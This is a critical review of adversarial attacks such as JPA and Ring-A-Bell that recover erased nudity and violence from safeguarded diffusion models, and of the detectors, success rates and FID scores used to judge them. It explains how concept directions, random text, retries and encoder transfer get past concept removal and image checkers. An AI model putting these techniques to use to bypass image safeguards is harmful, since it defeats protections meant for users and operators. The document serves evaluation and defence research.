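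The way some removal methods work makes that plausible. In cross-attention, the U-Net multiplies the embedding c by two matrices, Wₖ and Wᵥ, to get K and V. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes how editing methods choose new matrices. The new matrices map each listed embedding of the unwanted concept to the result for a harmless substitute, while changing the results for a list of other concepts as little as possible. For instance, "snow" might now produce what "rain" used to produce. Multiplication by a matrix is linear, so the edit carries over to embeddings that resemble the listed ones. An embedding that produces the concept but doesn't resemble the listed ones may keep some of its old effect.

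The Ring-A-Bell team similarly reasons that removal may cut the link between a concept and its usual words while leaving less obvious links in place. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) accepts this explanation and erases a concept across many wordings instead of one keyword. It reports that this makes concepts much harder to recover.

Lu and colleagues distinguish removal that steers the model around a concept it can still draw, which they call avoidance, from removal that destroys the ability to draw it. Their figures suggest that UCE and ESD-x work by avoidance and that gradient ascent is much closer to destruction. But after gradient ascent the classifier recognised unrelated concepts only 52% of the time, compared with 75% after UCE. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) describes the same trade-off among methods that act during sampling, which range from strong erasure that damages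 neighbouring concepts to careful erasure that lets some of the erased concept through.

Lu and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't require a search for adversarial words. The original model carried out the first 5 of 50 steps, and the edited model finished the picture. The classifier recognised the erased concept in 43% of the finished pictures for UCE, 33% for ESD-u and 1% for gradient ascent. UnlearnDiffAtk had reached only 7% against RECE, but this test reached 37%, which shows that a model can resist adversarial text and still be able to draw the erased concept.

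Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, come closest to testing whether a model still responds to an added direction after a concept has been erased. They compared the original model's internal signals for paired prompts, such as the same scene with a cat and with a dog. They built a fixed direction from the differences and added it inside the erased model's U-Net, leaving the prompt and weights unchanged. They tested 13 concepts and six removal methods. Under their criterion, the concept returned in 26 of 28 combinations for objects and nudity, but in only 14 of 39 for artistic styles and copyrighted material.

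JPA uses a plain average difference. Shi and colleagues compared this kind of direction with their main one, which they built from a few dozen selected features. Their main direction restored the concept in 40% of test pictures on average, compared with 20% for the plain average and 2% for random directions. The gap was wider for nudity, at 66% against 18%, but the plain average did better for styles. A plain average may therefore be a fairly weak tool for nudity, at least inside the U-Net.

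Shi and colleagues call their main results exploratory, partly because they reused test scenes while developing the method. The reported success rate for cats erased with UCE was 76%, but in a later test with new pictures and a procedure fixed in advance, the direction succeeded in only 7 of 48 cases, while a random direction succeeded in none. The detector also sometimes gave favorable scores to pictures with cat fur but no cat.

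Such results do not prove that the concept survived, because the direction comes from the original model. It carries information about cats and could produce one even when the prompt did not mention a cat. Shi and colleagues leave open how much the edited model retained and how much they put back. A similar question applies to JPA, because the unchanged encoder supplies the U-Net with a new description of the erased concept. The distinction matters little to someone defending a service if the picture appears, but it matters for the repair, since further edits to the U-Net would not stop the encoder from supplying that description.

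Some newer methods edit the encoder for this reason. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) changes only early layers of the text encoder to give an erased concept a different embedding. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) inserts a component into the encoder that switches off features tied to the concept. An attacker who prepares text on the public CLIP is then using the wrong embedding space. The attack could still work, as it did at lower success rates when Ma and colleagues prepared prompts on other encoders, but it is no longer true that removal leaves r unchanged.

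## How harm, fidelity and control are measured

Ma and colleagues claim three kinds of control. The pairs of opposites select which concept the attack adds, λ should set how much of it appears, and keeping the user's original words should preserve the rest of the scene. An attack can have one of these abilities without the others. If adding snow to a harbour scene produced a blizzard with no harbour in sight, the attack would have added the right concept but failed to preserve the rest of the scene. An attack that kept the harbour but added the same heavy snow at every value of λ would offer no control over strength.

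Ma and colleagues report two numbers, the attack success rate (ASR) and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). ASR measures how often a detector found the concept, and FID compares two collections of pictures. Neither measures how strongly the concept appears in a single picture.

### What the detectors detect

Ma and colleagues detect nudity with NudeNet, a program that finds body parts in a picture and gives each one a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. Testers choose which labels count as nudity and the minimum confidence required, and their choices differ. Ma and colleagues count exposed buttocks, while *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* does not. *SHIFT* (2026) counts nine kinds of exposed body part, including feet and bellies.

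The confidence threshold varies as much. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) uses 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.6 for FLUX.1, both to match earlier work. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 because NudeNet raises many false alarms at lower thresholds. A picture whose only detection has a confidence of 0.5 counts as unsafe at the 0.45 threshold but safe at 0.6 and 0.8. Rates within one table are comparable if the tester kept the settings fixed, but rates from different papers usually aren't.

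For violence, Ma and colleagues use Q16, which classifies the whole picture. According to *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026), Q16 computes the picture's CLIP embedding, finds the closest match among a few stored embeddings, and labels the picture "safe" or "unsafe" depending on which one matched. Because Q16 does not identify what is unsafe about the picture, a high Q16 rate in a violence test is weak evidence that the attack added violence in particular.

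Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, measured how well such detectors recognise generated pictures that people had annotated as risky. Q16 recognised 88.5% of the bloody pictures and 79.2% of those with weapons or conflict, but only 10.5% of the sexually explicit ones. A detector for sexual content recognised 97.8% of the explicit pictures but only 2.2% of the bloody ones. Ma and colleagues were therefore right to use a different detector for each concept. But an attack that adds blood will look somewhat stronger under Q16 than one that adds weapons, even if both succeed equally often.

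NudeNet's developer reports an accuracy above 90%, based on nude pictures from online sources. *UnsafeBench* (2024) found that NudeNet and several other detectors did worse on generated pictures than on real photographs. For Stable Diffusion's own checker, the F1 score (which penalizes both misses and false alarms, and is at best 1) fell from 0.833 to 0.727.

These errors distort success rates in a predictable way:

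measured rate = true rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Suppose a detector misses 10% of unsafe pictures and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If an attack's true success rate is 65%, the measured rate will be about 60%, which makes a weak safeguard look slightly better than it is. At a true rate of 10%, the measured rate rises to 13.5%, so a strong safeguard looks slightly worse.

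### Checking the detectors against people

*Prompting4Debugging* had people look at every picture that its detectors flagged. This reveals false alarms but not misses, because nobody looked at the unflagged pictures.

For *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people independently labelled a random sample of 400 generated pictures as safe or unsafe, then settled their disagreements by discussion. Before discussion, their Cohen's κ was 0.786, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Stable Diffusion's checker matched the human verdict on 59.0% of the pictures, the Unsafe Diffusion classifier on 73.5%, and Moderation API on 89.2%. A coin toss would match about half, so a success rate that depends on Stable Diffusion's checker means very little.

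Many newer tests ask a multimodal model, a language model that also accepts pictures, whether a picture is unsafe. The wording of the question strongly affects the answer. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, a small model recognised 71.0% of the risky pictures when given only a general definition of the category, and 91.8% when given a description of the particular risky elements to look for. Larger models from the same family did no better with these descriptions. One more than twice the size recognised 76.5%, and one about ten times the size recognised 89.5%. These figures cover only risky pictures, so they do not measure how often the models wrongly flag safe ones.

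Two automatic judges can also agree and both be wrong. *UnsafeBench* reports 58 hateful pictures that both Q16 and GPT-4V, a multimodal model from OpenAI, had classified as safe. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance* scored the same nudity pictures with a multimodal judge and with NudeNet, and warns that a difference in ranking doesn't show which judge is right about any single picture. Only people can settle that, and they should not know which method produced the picture. For *SHIFT*, two people judged 120 pictures per concept without knowing whether the safeguard had been on.

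### What counts as a success

Even with a perfect detector, "attack success rate" can mean several things. Ma and colleagues' tables only make sense if a success means that the detector found nudity or violence. But they describe the rate as the number of adversarial prompts that "bypass the NSFW detector", which, taken literally, would count pictures in which the detector found nothing.

Confusion arises because detectors are used both to block harmful pictures and to measure whether an attack has produced them. The attacker wants a picture to pass the first check but be flagged as harmful by the second. *PIXJAIL* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) separates the two uses. It counts an attack as successful only if the safety filter lets the picture through and a separate judge finds that the picture fulfils the original harmful request. It also reports a bypass rate, which requires only that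 the picture get past the filter. Any good filter lets harmless pictures through, so an attack can have a bypass rate of 100% without producing anything harmful.

The number of attempts matters too. The seed is the number that fixes a picture's starting noise, so one prompt gives a different picture for each seed. With K attempts per prompt, the usual rate is:

ASR-K = (number of prompts with at least one success in K attempts) / (number of prompts)

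If a prompt counts as successful when any of its K pictures succeeds, the success rate can only rise with K. *JANUS* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) reports 12.40% for one of its attacks with one picture per prompt, 30.80% with four and 43.15% with eight. (The one-picture figure may be wrong, since the paper's own definition gives 94.25% × 17.30%, or 16.3%.) If every picture had the same 12.4% chance of success, 65% of prompts would succeed within eight pictures. The reported rate is much lower, which suggests that some prompts work repeatedly and others almost never do.

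Testers use several versions of this rule. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* generates two pictures and counts the prompt if either is risky. Ring-A-Bell generates one picture per prompt from a fixed seed, but its Union variant gives three chances, which raised success from 36% to 56% for nudity on ESD. Ma and colleagues do not state how many pictures they generated per prompt.

### Comparing a picture with its prompt

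An attack that produces an unsafe picture unrelated to the request has failed on fidelity, which the detectors above don't measure. One common check uses CLIP again, taking the cosine similarity between the picture's embedding and the prompt's as a rough measure of how well they match. Sheng and colleagues apply a cut-off of 0.26 wherever an attack's success depends on meaning, and Ma and colleagues used the same value when they ran SneakyPrompt.

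A cut-off turns a gradual loss of meaning into another yes-or-no result, and 0.26 is not a natural boundary. Zheng and colleagues take an average similarity of 0.24 on DALL·E 3 as evidence that their attack preserved the prompts' meaning, although a single picture with that score would fail the 0.26 test. They also note that CLIP is too coarse to measure harm, since a picture of a clothed person can score well against a prompt for a nude one, so they report a separate score for how explicit the pictures are.

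Using CLIP in both the attack and its evaluation is a further problem. JPA searches for text that CLIP places near a target, and Q16 and CLIP similarity then use a CLIP image encoder to score the result. An oddity in CLIP could therefore both help the attack and inflate its score. A measure that doesn't depend on CLIP would be more convincing.

*Prompting4Debugging* computes the similarity between the picture that an unprotected model makes from the original prompt and the one that the safeguarded model makes from the adversarial prompt. This pairs each result with its own request, which FID doesn't do.

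### What FID measures

To compute FID, a program passes every picture through an image classifier and records 2,048 numbers, called features, for each. It then summarizes each collection by its average features μ and its covariance Σ, a table of how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The distance between two collections is:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr adds up the entries on the table's diagonal. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If one collection has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other has 5 and 3, their FID is 3² + 2² = 13.

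Ma and colleagues measure fidelity with FID. For reference, they made 1,000 pictures per concept by running the test prompts through Stable Diffusion without its safety checker. They take a higher FID to mean that an attack's pictures differ more in meaning from the reference pictures.

FID does not depend on which picture was made for which prompt. Suppose an attack drew a forest whenever the user asked for a harbour, and vice versa. Every picture would be wrong, but if users asked for the two scenes equally often, the collection would contain the right mixture and its FID could still be excellent.

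The reference pictures also come from an unprotected model running prompts for unsafe content, so many of them presumably contain nudity. An attack that kept every scene intact but failed to add nudity would still differ from the reference because the nudity was missing. FID therefore reflects both fidelity and the attack's success, so a low FID is not independent evidence that the attack preserved the rest of the prompt's content.

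The collections are also too small to estimate the covariance table, which has about 2.1 million distinct entries for 2,048 features. If each of the 142 nudity prompts gave one picture, Ma and colleagues had only about 291,000 numbers (142 × 2,048) from which to estimate them. Two pictures define a line and three define a plane, so 142 pictures can differ from one another in at most 141 independent directions. The estimated variation in the other 1,907 directions is exactly zero, regardless of how much the attack's pictures would vary with more prompts. Even the 1,000 reference pictures cover fewer than half of the 2,048 directions.

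FID is usually too high when it is computed from few pictures. Two batches made by the same model from the same prompts score above zero just because they contain different pictures. This excess matters less when a tester compares attacks using equal numbers of pictures, since much of it is common to all of them. Ma and colleagues could have measured the excess by comparing a fresh batch of 142 unprotected pictures with their reference. Without that figure, readers can't tell how close 131 is to the best possible score.

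### JPA's results for λ

Ma and colleagues ran JPA at six values of λ:

| λ | Success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.43% | 133.25 |
| 2 | 64.17% | 133.46 |
| 3 | 67.16% | 131.11 |
| 4 | 59.15% | 137.60 |
| 5 | 63.43% | 135.46 |
| 6 | 65.67% | 136.64 |

The safeguard is not named, but the figures for λ = 3 match those in the paper's nudity test against ESD, so the table presumably describes that test.

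Their reading is that raising λ improves the attack up to a threshold. The evidence for this is a three-point gain between λ = 2 and λ = 3, or about four prompts out of 142. For a success rate near 65%, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 142) ≈ 0.078

The margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, as large as the gap between the best and worst rows. A straight line fitted to the six rates is almost flat, falling about 0.1 points per unit of λ. The rates vary less than six independent samples of this size normally would. Ma and colleagues presumably used the same prompts each time, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison could detect a smaller effect, but they don't publish per-prompt results.

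The runs may also have used different numbers of prompts. With one picture for each of 142 prompts, every rate should be a whole number divided by 142, but only 59.15% fits (84 out of 142). The rates for λ = 3, 5 and 6 match 90, 85 and 88 out of 134. If some runs did cover fewer prompts, the dip at λ = 4 may reflect a different set of prompts rather than a different strength.

The table also has no results for λ below 1. The unaltered prompts succeeded against ESD 10.56% of the time, so the large increase happens somewhere between no attack and λ = 1. By JPA's cosine measure, the target embedding may also change direction fastest in this range. A run at λ = 0 would use the same search without adding the concept, which matters because even random characters raised success against ESD to 38%.

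The claim of precise control therefore rests on example pictures. Ma and colleagues show one prompt at increasing values of λ, with more nudity in the later pictures, and add further examples in an appendix. These show that a graded result is possible for some prompts, but because Ma and colleagues chose which examples to print, readers can't tell from them how often it happens.

### Ring-A-Bell's results for η

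Ring-A-Bell tested different values of its strength coefficient, η, on 95 prompts for nudity and 250 for violence. The table gives the success rates in percent for the unprotected model and six safeguards.

| Safeguard | Nudity, η = 2 | η = 2.5 | η = 3 | η = 3.5 | Violence, η = 4 | η = 4.5 | η = 5 | η = 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 88.4 | 87.4 | 88.4 | 93.6 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 96.4 |
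| ESD | 31.6 | 24.2 | 29.5 | 28.4 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 59.2 | 54.0 |
| SLD-Max | 32.6 | 28.4 | 32.6 | 29.5 | 16.0 | 16.8 | 17.6 | 19.2 |
| SLD-Strong | 52.6 | 56.8 | 64.2 | 60.0 | 36.4 | 41.6 | 46.4 | 50.0 |
| SLD-Medium | 84.2 | 86.3 | 88.4 | 90.5 | 68.0 | 71.6 | 77.2 | 76.4 |
| Negative prompt | 27.4 | 35.8 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 66.0 | 66.8 | 73.2 | 80.0 |
| FMN | 64.2 | 68.4 | 71.6 | 76.8 | 77.2 | 70.4 | 78.4 | 79.6 |

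For violence, success is higher at η = 5.5 than at η = 4 in every row. It rises by about 14 points for SLD-Strong and for negative prompts, which is more than chance would readily explain with 250 prompts. The 8-point gain for SLD-Medium is borderline, and the remaining rows gain less than 4. These gains are better evidence for a strength effect than anything in JPA's table.

For nudity, the success rate follows no common trend as η increases. It rises steadily against FMN and SLD-Medium, falls slightly against ESD and SLD-Max, and fluctuates elsewhere. With only 95 prompts, even the gain of almost 13 points against FMN could be due to chance. The team concludes that η = 3 works best for nudity, but the differences are too small to single out one value.

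A rising success rate would still not prove control over strength. Suppose 40% of pictures are extremely violent at a low η and 60% at a high η, while the rest contain no violence. Then η would affect how often violence appears, but nobody could use it to produce a mildly violent picture. This is plausible, given the sudden jumps that Butt and colleagues saw in FLUX.1.

### How a yes-or-no rate can hide control

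Success rates that stay flat as λ changes don't disprove control either. If people scored harm from 0 to 10 and a detector flagged anything above 3, five pictures might score 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6 at a low λ, and 8, 8, 9, 9 and 10 at a high λ. The average would rise from 4.8 to 8.8, but the success rate would be 100% both times. In the violence test, the success rate on the unprotected model is 96.4%, so it also has little room to rise.

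Pushing images closer to an unsafe concept can lower the measured rate of harm. *Mind the Trojan Horse* (2025) found that doing so degraded image quality, so NudeNet missed more of the nudity and the model looked safer than it was.

Filters can have a similar effect. Zheng and colleagues generated prompts from a mixture of a harmful request and a cleaned version of it, and fixed the proportion at several values. As the share of the harmful request increased, the pictures became more explicit and the filters blocked more of them. An overall success rate combines these opposing effects, so it can stay level or fall while the pictures that get through become more explicit. Their separate harm score showed this change.

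The average of a graded score can also mislead. Zheng and colleagues report an average harm score of 0.33 on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which could mean that a third of the pictures are extreme or that all of them are mild. A test of control needs the whole distribution. A tester also can't use NudeNet's confidence as the scale, because it measures how sure the detector is of what it has found, not how explicit the picture is.

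### A test that could settle the question

An adequate test would start from prompts that don't already contain the concept, because with I2P prompts, both the prompt and the added direction can contribute to the result. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that JPA is less effective with entirely safe prompts, but they give no figures.

The tester would then run each prompt at λ = 0 and at several values below and above 1. JPA's search starts from randomly chosen words, so with only one search per value, a lucky start could look like an effect of λ. The tester would therefore run several searches at each value and generate several pictures from each resulting prompt, using the same seeds at every λ. Fifty prompts, seven values of λ, three searches and four seeds would give 4,200 pictures. A multimodal judge could score all of them, and people could score a random sample that includes pictures in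 which the judge found nothing.

The judge and the human scorers should rate how strongly the concept appears, using a scale that describes each level and without knowing the value of λ. They should also rate concepts that the attack was not meant to add, because a direction meant to add violence does not control which concept appears if it brings in nudity as well. The tester could then repeat the runs with a random direction of the same length, as Shi and colleagues did inside the U-Net. If the random direction worked as well, the results could not be attributed to the concept direction.

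Fidelity needs a separate score that the added concept doesn't affect. For each prompt, the tester could list the harmless elements, such as the harbour, the boats and the evening light, and have the scorers mark which ones appear in the image. Plotting the number that appear against the strength score would show how much of the scene is lost as the added concept gets stronger.

Control would then mean that the strength score rises with λ for most individual prompts, not only on average. "Precise" control is a stronger claim because the strength must also be predictable. The tester would choose a λ that gave a moderate result on one set of prompts, apply it to new prompts, and measure how far the pictures miss the intended level. If the new pictures range from harmless to extreme, λ influences the outcome but doesn't control it precisely.

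Most of this testing doesn't require unsafe pictures. A tester could use ESD to erase snow, run JPA's method with a snow direction, and have people score the depth of the snow. This would be easier on the scorers than rating unsafe pictures. The annotators for *T2I-RiskyPrompt* took a ten-minute break after every half hour and could withdraw at any time because the pictures might upset them. A result for snow might not hold for nudity or violence, which safeguards treat differently, but it would show whether adding a direction to a text embedding can set the strength of a concept at all.

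## The authors' tests on open models and online services

Ma and colleagues mostly measured how often JPA makes a safeguarded model produce nudity or violence, compared with other attacks, rather than control over strength. They ran their 142 nudity prompts and 90 violence prompts on models protected by ESD, FMN, a negative prompt, or SLD at three strengths. They fine-tuned the ESD and FMN models themselves, once to remove nudity and once to remove violence.

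They compared JPA with the white-box attacks P4D and UnlearnDiff and with three attacks they call black-box: QF-Attack, Ring-A-Bell and SneakyPrompt. They also ran the unaltered prompts and a baseline that adds random text.

### Success rates for nudity

Ma and colleagues report these success rates, in percent:

| Attack | ESD | FMN | SLD-Max | SLD-Strong | SLD-Medium | Negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
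| None | 10.56 | 66.90 | 3.79 | 13.38 | 26.76 | 12.09 |
| QF-Attack | 5.94 | 36.77 | 9.47 | 11.59 | 22.15 | 4.21 |
| Random text | 38.03 | 96.47 | 48.59 | 54.23 | 75.35 | 33.33 |
| SneakyPrompt | 42.01 | 95.17 | 50.45 | 59.74 | 73.20 | 35.19 |
| P4D | 45.86 | 97.74 | 50.61 | 60.90 | 75.71 | 36.43 |
| UnlearnDiff | 51.00 | 96.48 | 56.34 | 61.97 | 76.76 | 38.02 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 53.30 | 94.21 | 57.57 | 69.05 | 87.65 | 56.97 |
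| JPA | 67.16 | 97.01 | 62.04 | 71.83 | 90.85 | 64.79 |

JPA has the highest success rate everywhere except on FMN, where P4D is slightly ahead. The FMN results are almost useless for judging the attacks, because two thirds of the unaltered prompts already succeed, and the success counts for random text and JPA differ by at most one prompt.

JPA outperforms Ring-A-Bell, the most similar method, under all six safeguards, by 14 points on ESD and by 3 to 8 points on the others. If we treat two runs of 142 prompts as separate samples, a difference between success rates near 50% has to exceed about 11 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so only the lead on ESD is clear. However, Ma and colleagues used the version of Ring-A-Bell that gets three attempts per prompt, which makes it harder to outperform.

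The 67.16% figure, like several of the other λ results, matches a whole number of successes out of 134 prompts but not out of 142. JPA's 97.01% on FMN also fits 134 prompts (130 successes), while three of its other four rates fit 142. The published paper repeats the 67.16% from the first version without explaining it. If eight prompts are missing, the rate over all 142 would be between 63% (if all eight failed) and 69% (if all eight succeeded), so JPA would still lead.

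The 67.16% rate is also the highest among the settings that Ma and colleagues report trying on ESD. The other five values of λ gave an average of 63.4%. The length of the added text mattered much more than λ, with rates from 22.48% to 67.16% across six lengths. If Ma and colleagues chose the best setting using the same prompts on which they then compared the attacks, a fresh set of prompts would probably give a somewhat lower rate.

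In the first version of the paper, Ma and colleagues wrote that different values of λ "do not significantly affect the effectiveness of JPA". This statement fits the six success rates better than the published version's claim that effectiveness improves up to a threshold.

### How much random text achieves

Random text raises the success rate on ESD from 10.56% to 38.03%, even though it uses no concept direction and no search. An attack's lead over random text is therefore a better measure of its method than its lead over the unaltered prompts. The table gives these leads in percentage points, and its last column gives random text's gain as a share of JPA's. On ESD, for example, random text gains 27.5 points over the unaltered prompts, which is 49% of JPA's 56.6-point gain.

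| Safeguard | UnlearnDiff | Ring-A-Bell | JPA | Random text's share of JPA's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 13.0 | 15.3 | 29.1 | 49% |
| FMN | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 | 98% |
| SLD-Max | 7.8 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 77% |
| SLD-Strong | 7.7 | 14.8 | 17.6 | 70% |
| SLD-Medium | 1.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 | 76% |
| Negative prompt | 4.7 | 23.6 | 31.5 | 40% |

JPA beats random text by more than chance would readily explain under every safeguard except FMN, so the method does add something. But against all three strengths of SLD, random text also produces at least 70% of the improvement. UnlearnDiff clearly beats random text only on ESD. The white-box attacks did little better than random characters in Ma and colleagues' tests, though they present JPA's win over those attacks as a major result.

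The published paper says only that the random baseline used "random character selection" and does not give the number of attempts. According to the paper's first version, the random text was as long as the text JPA added. The reported 29 minutes per prompt suggests that the baseline made many attempts and checked the pictures.

Repeated attempts could explain much of its success. If one picture has a probability p of containing nudity, at least one of K independent pictures contains it with probability

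1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

On FMN, the unaltered prompts succeed 66.90% of the time, so three pictures per prompt would give 96.4%, almost exactly the rate for random text. On ESD, four pictures would give 36%. Three to six pictures would roughly match random text under every safeguard except SLD-Max, which would need about 17. In practice, more pictures would be needed, because some prompts almost never succeed however often someone retries them. Even so, most of the gain may have come from generating more pictures rather than from the random text itself.

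QF-Attack's results suggest the same thing. It also adds a short string to the prompt, but does worse than the unaltered prompt under five of the six safeguards. An optimised string should not do so much worse than a random one if both have the same number of attempts. QF-Attack may have done badly partly because Ma and colleagues had to adapt it to a task it was not made for.

An easy way to separate the two explanations would be to run the unaltered prompts with as many attempts as the random baseline had. Ma and colleagues do not report such a run.

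JPA may also have had repeated attempts. The main text describes a search that uses only the text encoder, but the pseudocode in the published paper's appendix lists the target model as an input and checks its output in every round to decide whether to stop. As printed, the loop stops when the safety checker catches the prompt. That makes no sense for an attack, so the check is presumably meant to test whether the picture contains nudity. If the tests followed this procedure, the target's output determined when the search ended but did not guide it. The success rates would then include retries, and the attack would need access to the target's pictures. The pseudocode may be careless, but the paper doesn't otherwise explain when the search stopped.

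One result suggests that JPA adds the intended concept instead of merely confusing the safeguard. Ma and colleagues measured the CLIP similarity between pictures from successful attacks and the word "nudity". JPA scored higher than random text under all six safeguards, with an average of 0.2575 against 0.2170 on ESD. Since this comparison leaves out failed attacks, a higher success rate alone can't explain the difference. Ma and colleagues present the scores as evidence that JPA preserves the meaning of the original picture, but similarity to the word "nudity" cannot measure that. The test also favours JPA, because JPA uses CLIP to prepare its prompts.

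### The same baseline in different hands

The other attacks' success rates depend heavily on who ran them. UnlearnDiff's developers reported a 76% success rate for nudity on ESD, while Ma and colleagues measured 51%, although they say they followed the developers' choice of 142 prompts. The developers' figures for unaltered prompts and random text were also higher, at 20% and 58%, so Ma and colleagues may have used a stricter detector setting or fewer attempts. JPA's 67% is higher than the 51% Ma and colleagues measured for UnlearnDiff but lower than the 76% its developers reported.

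The results for SneakyPrompt differ even more. *Ring-A-Bell!* also tested it, on 95 nudity prompts, and found the following success rates:

| Tester | ESD | SLD-Max | SLD-Strong | SLD-Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell team | 12.63% | 3.16% | 7.37% | 27.37% |
| Ma and colleagues | 42.01% | 50.45% | 59.74% | 73.20% |

Both teams used the reinforcement-learning version with the same CLIP similarity threshold. The Ring-A-Bell team attributes SneakyPrompt's low rates in its tests to the method's stopping rule. SneakyPrompt looks for a prompt that gets past a filter, and a model with concept removal usually returns a harmless picture that the filter accepts. SneakyPrompt counts this as a success and stops. This explanation fits the results, since the rate on ESD is exactly what the team got with unaltered prompts. In Ma and colleagues' tests, SneakyPrompt instead performs about as well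 as random text. They may have let it continue until a detector found nudity, but they don't say so.

The choice of detector can affect results just as much. When the Ring-A-Bell team tested P4D on ESD, the success rate was 21% with the team's own, stricter version of NudeNet and 66% with the version P4D's developers had used. These figures follow the text of the Ring-A-Bell paper, whose table has the labels the other way round. To avoid differences like these, Sheng and colleagues later built a system that reproduces published attacks in a common test pipeline.

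Ma and colleagues' results for Ring-A-Bell are closer to those the Ring-A-Bell team reported. They found rates of 53.30% on ESD, 57.57% on SLD-Max and 94.21% on FMN, compared with the original 55.79%, 57.89% and 94.74%. Their rate was 17 points lower on SLD-Strong and about 8 points higher with a negative prompt. The two teams used different prompts, so some disagreement is unsurprising.

*Ring-A-Bell!* has no random-text baseline. Its attack raised the success rate on ESD from 12.63% to 35.79% with one configuration, and the rate rose further with three. The results don't show how much of the first increase random text would have matched, or how much of the second came from having three chances.

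### Success rates for violence

Attacks can differ much less in the violence tests because random text already succeeds with 83% to 100% of prompts, depending on the safeguard. JPA succeeds with 93% to 100%. The largest gap is on SLD-Max, where JPA reaches 94.28% and random text 83.33%, a difference of about ten prompts out of 90. On ESD the gap is about one prompt.

With the negative prompt, 84.44% of the unaltered prompts already succeeded, and every attack except QF-Attack reached 100%. The safeguard was weak, since according to the paper's first version it was the single word "violence". The Ring-A-Bell team used a list of eight terms, and only 28% of its unaltered prompts succeeded. Its prompts were also less extreme, so the wording of the safeguard may explain only part of the difference.

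Some of these figures changed between versions of the paper. In the first version, JPA, P4D, UnlearnDiff and random text all had success rates of 100% on FMN. In the published version, JPA still has 100%, but the other three have 97.88%, 98.87% and 98.87%, respectively. Ma and colleagues do not explain the change. JPA's rate of 97.85% on ESD is also impossible with one result per prompt for 90 or fewer prompts, though it would match 91 successes out of 93. These discrepancies are too small to change the overall findings, but they are another reason not to read much into differences of one or two points.

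### Preparing the prompt on a different encoder

Ma and colleagues ask whether their method, JPA, is "truly black-box". They point out that earlier attacks described as black-box still depend on Stable Diffusion's text encoder. JPA's main tests have the same weakness, because the prompts are prepared on CLIP and the attacked models also use CLIP.

To test whether the attack needs this match, they replaced CLIP with two other text encoders during preparation, while the target still used CLIP. The replacements were BERT, trained on books and Wikipedia, and T5, trained to turn one text into another. Both are language models that did not learn from pictures. The paper does not name the safeguard, but the success rate and FID with CLIP match the earlier results for ESD, so the table compares the success rates with that of random text on ESD.

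| Encoder used to prepare the prompt | Success rate | Lead over random text | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 67.17% | 29.1 points | 131.11 |
| T5 | 48.66% | 10.6 points | 168.56 |
| BERT | 40.92% | 2.9 points | 161.29 |
| None (random text) | 38.03% | – | 150.37 |

JPA loses most of its advantage over random text when the attacker's text encoder differs from the target's. With BERT, the success rate falls by 26 points, which leaves JPA only about four prompts ahead of random text. With T5, JPA keeps a little over a third of the lead it has with CLIP, and even that could be due to chance with 142 prompts. Both encoders also give a worse FID than random text. Ma and colleagues nonetheless conclude that JPA works with arbitrary text encoders and that the success rate "slightly decreases".

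Prompts could plausibly transfer between encoders to some extent. If the search finds ordinary words associated with the concept, a different encoder should capture part of that association. But if a string merely happens to have the right embedding in CLIP, there is no reason to expect it to have a corresponding embedding in BERT, or vice versa. The experiment covers only one target encoder, and results could be better for two encoders with similar training. It supports the claim that JPA does not need the diffusion model's weights, but gives little support to the claim that it does not need the target's encoder.

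In the paper's appendix, Ma and colleagues describe JPA more cautiously, as a transfer attack that uses CLIP, an accessible component of the target, and then applies the result to the whole system. This accurately describes the tests on Stable Diffusion.

### Adding an image checker

An operator can combine concept removal with an image checker, and the Ring-A-Bell team tested its attack against this combination. The table gives the success rates of the single-configuration attack with and without Stable Diffusion's own checker.

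| Concept removal | Nudity, no checker | Nudity, checker | Violence, no checker | Violence, checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.68% | 30.53% | 96.4% | 82.8% |
| ESD | 35.79% | 9.47% | 54.0% | 49.2% |
| FMN | 68.42% | 28.42% | 79.6% | 74.4% |
| SLD-Max | 42.11% | 7.37% | 19.2% | 18.0% |
| SLD-Strong | 61.05% | 12.63% | 50.0% | 44.0% |
| SLD-Medium | 91.58% | 35.79% | 76.4% | 68.4% |
| Negative prompt | 34.74% | 8.42% | 80.0% | 68.0% |

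For nudity, the checker blocks 58% to 82% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. On ESD, it reduces successes from 34 of 95 prompts to 9. The unaltered prompts succeed 5 times against the same two safeguards, so the attack adds only four successes. Trying three configurations raises the success rate to 22.11%, so a persistent attacker does better than with a single attempt.

For violence, the checker prevents only 6% to 15% of the successes. This is to be expected, since Rando and colleagues had found that it screens for sexual content but not for violence. A checker examines the picture, not the prompt, so unusual wording alone can't deceive it, but it has to be able to detect the relevant kind of harm.

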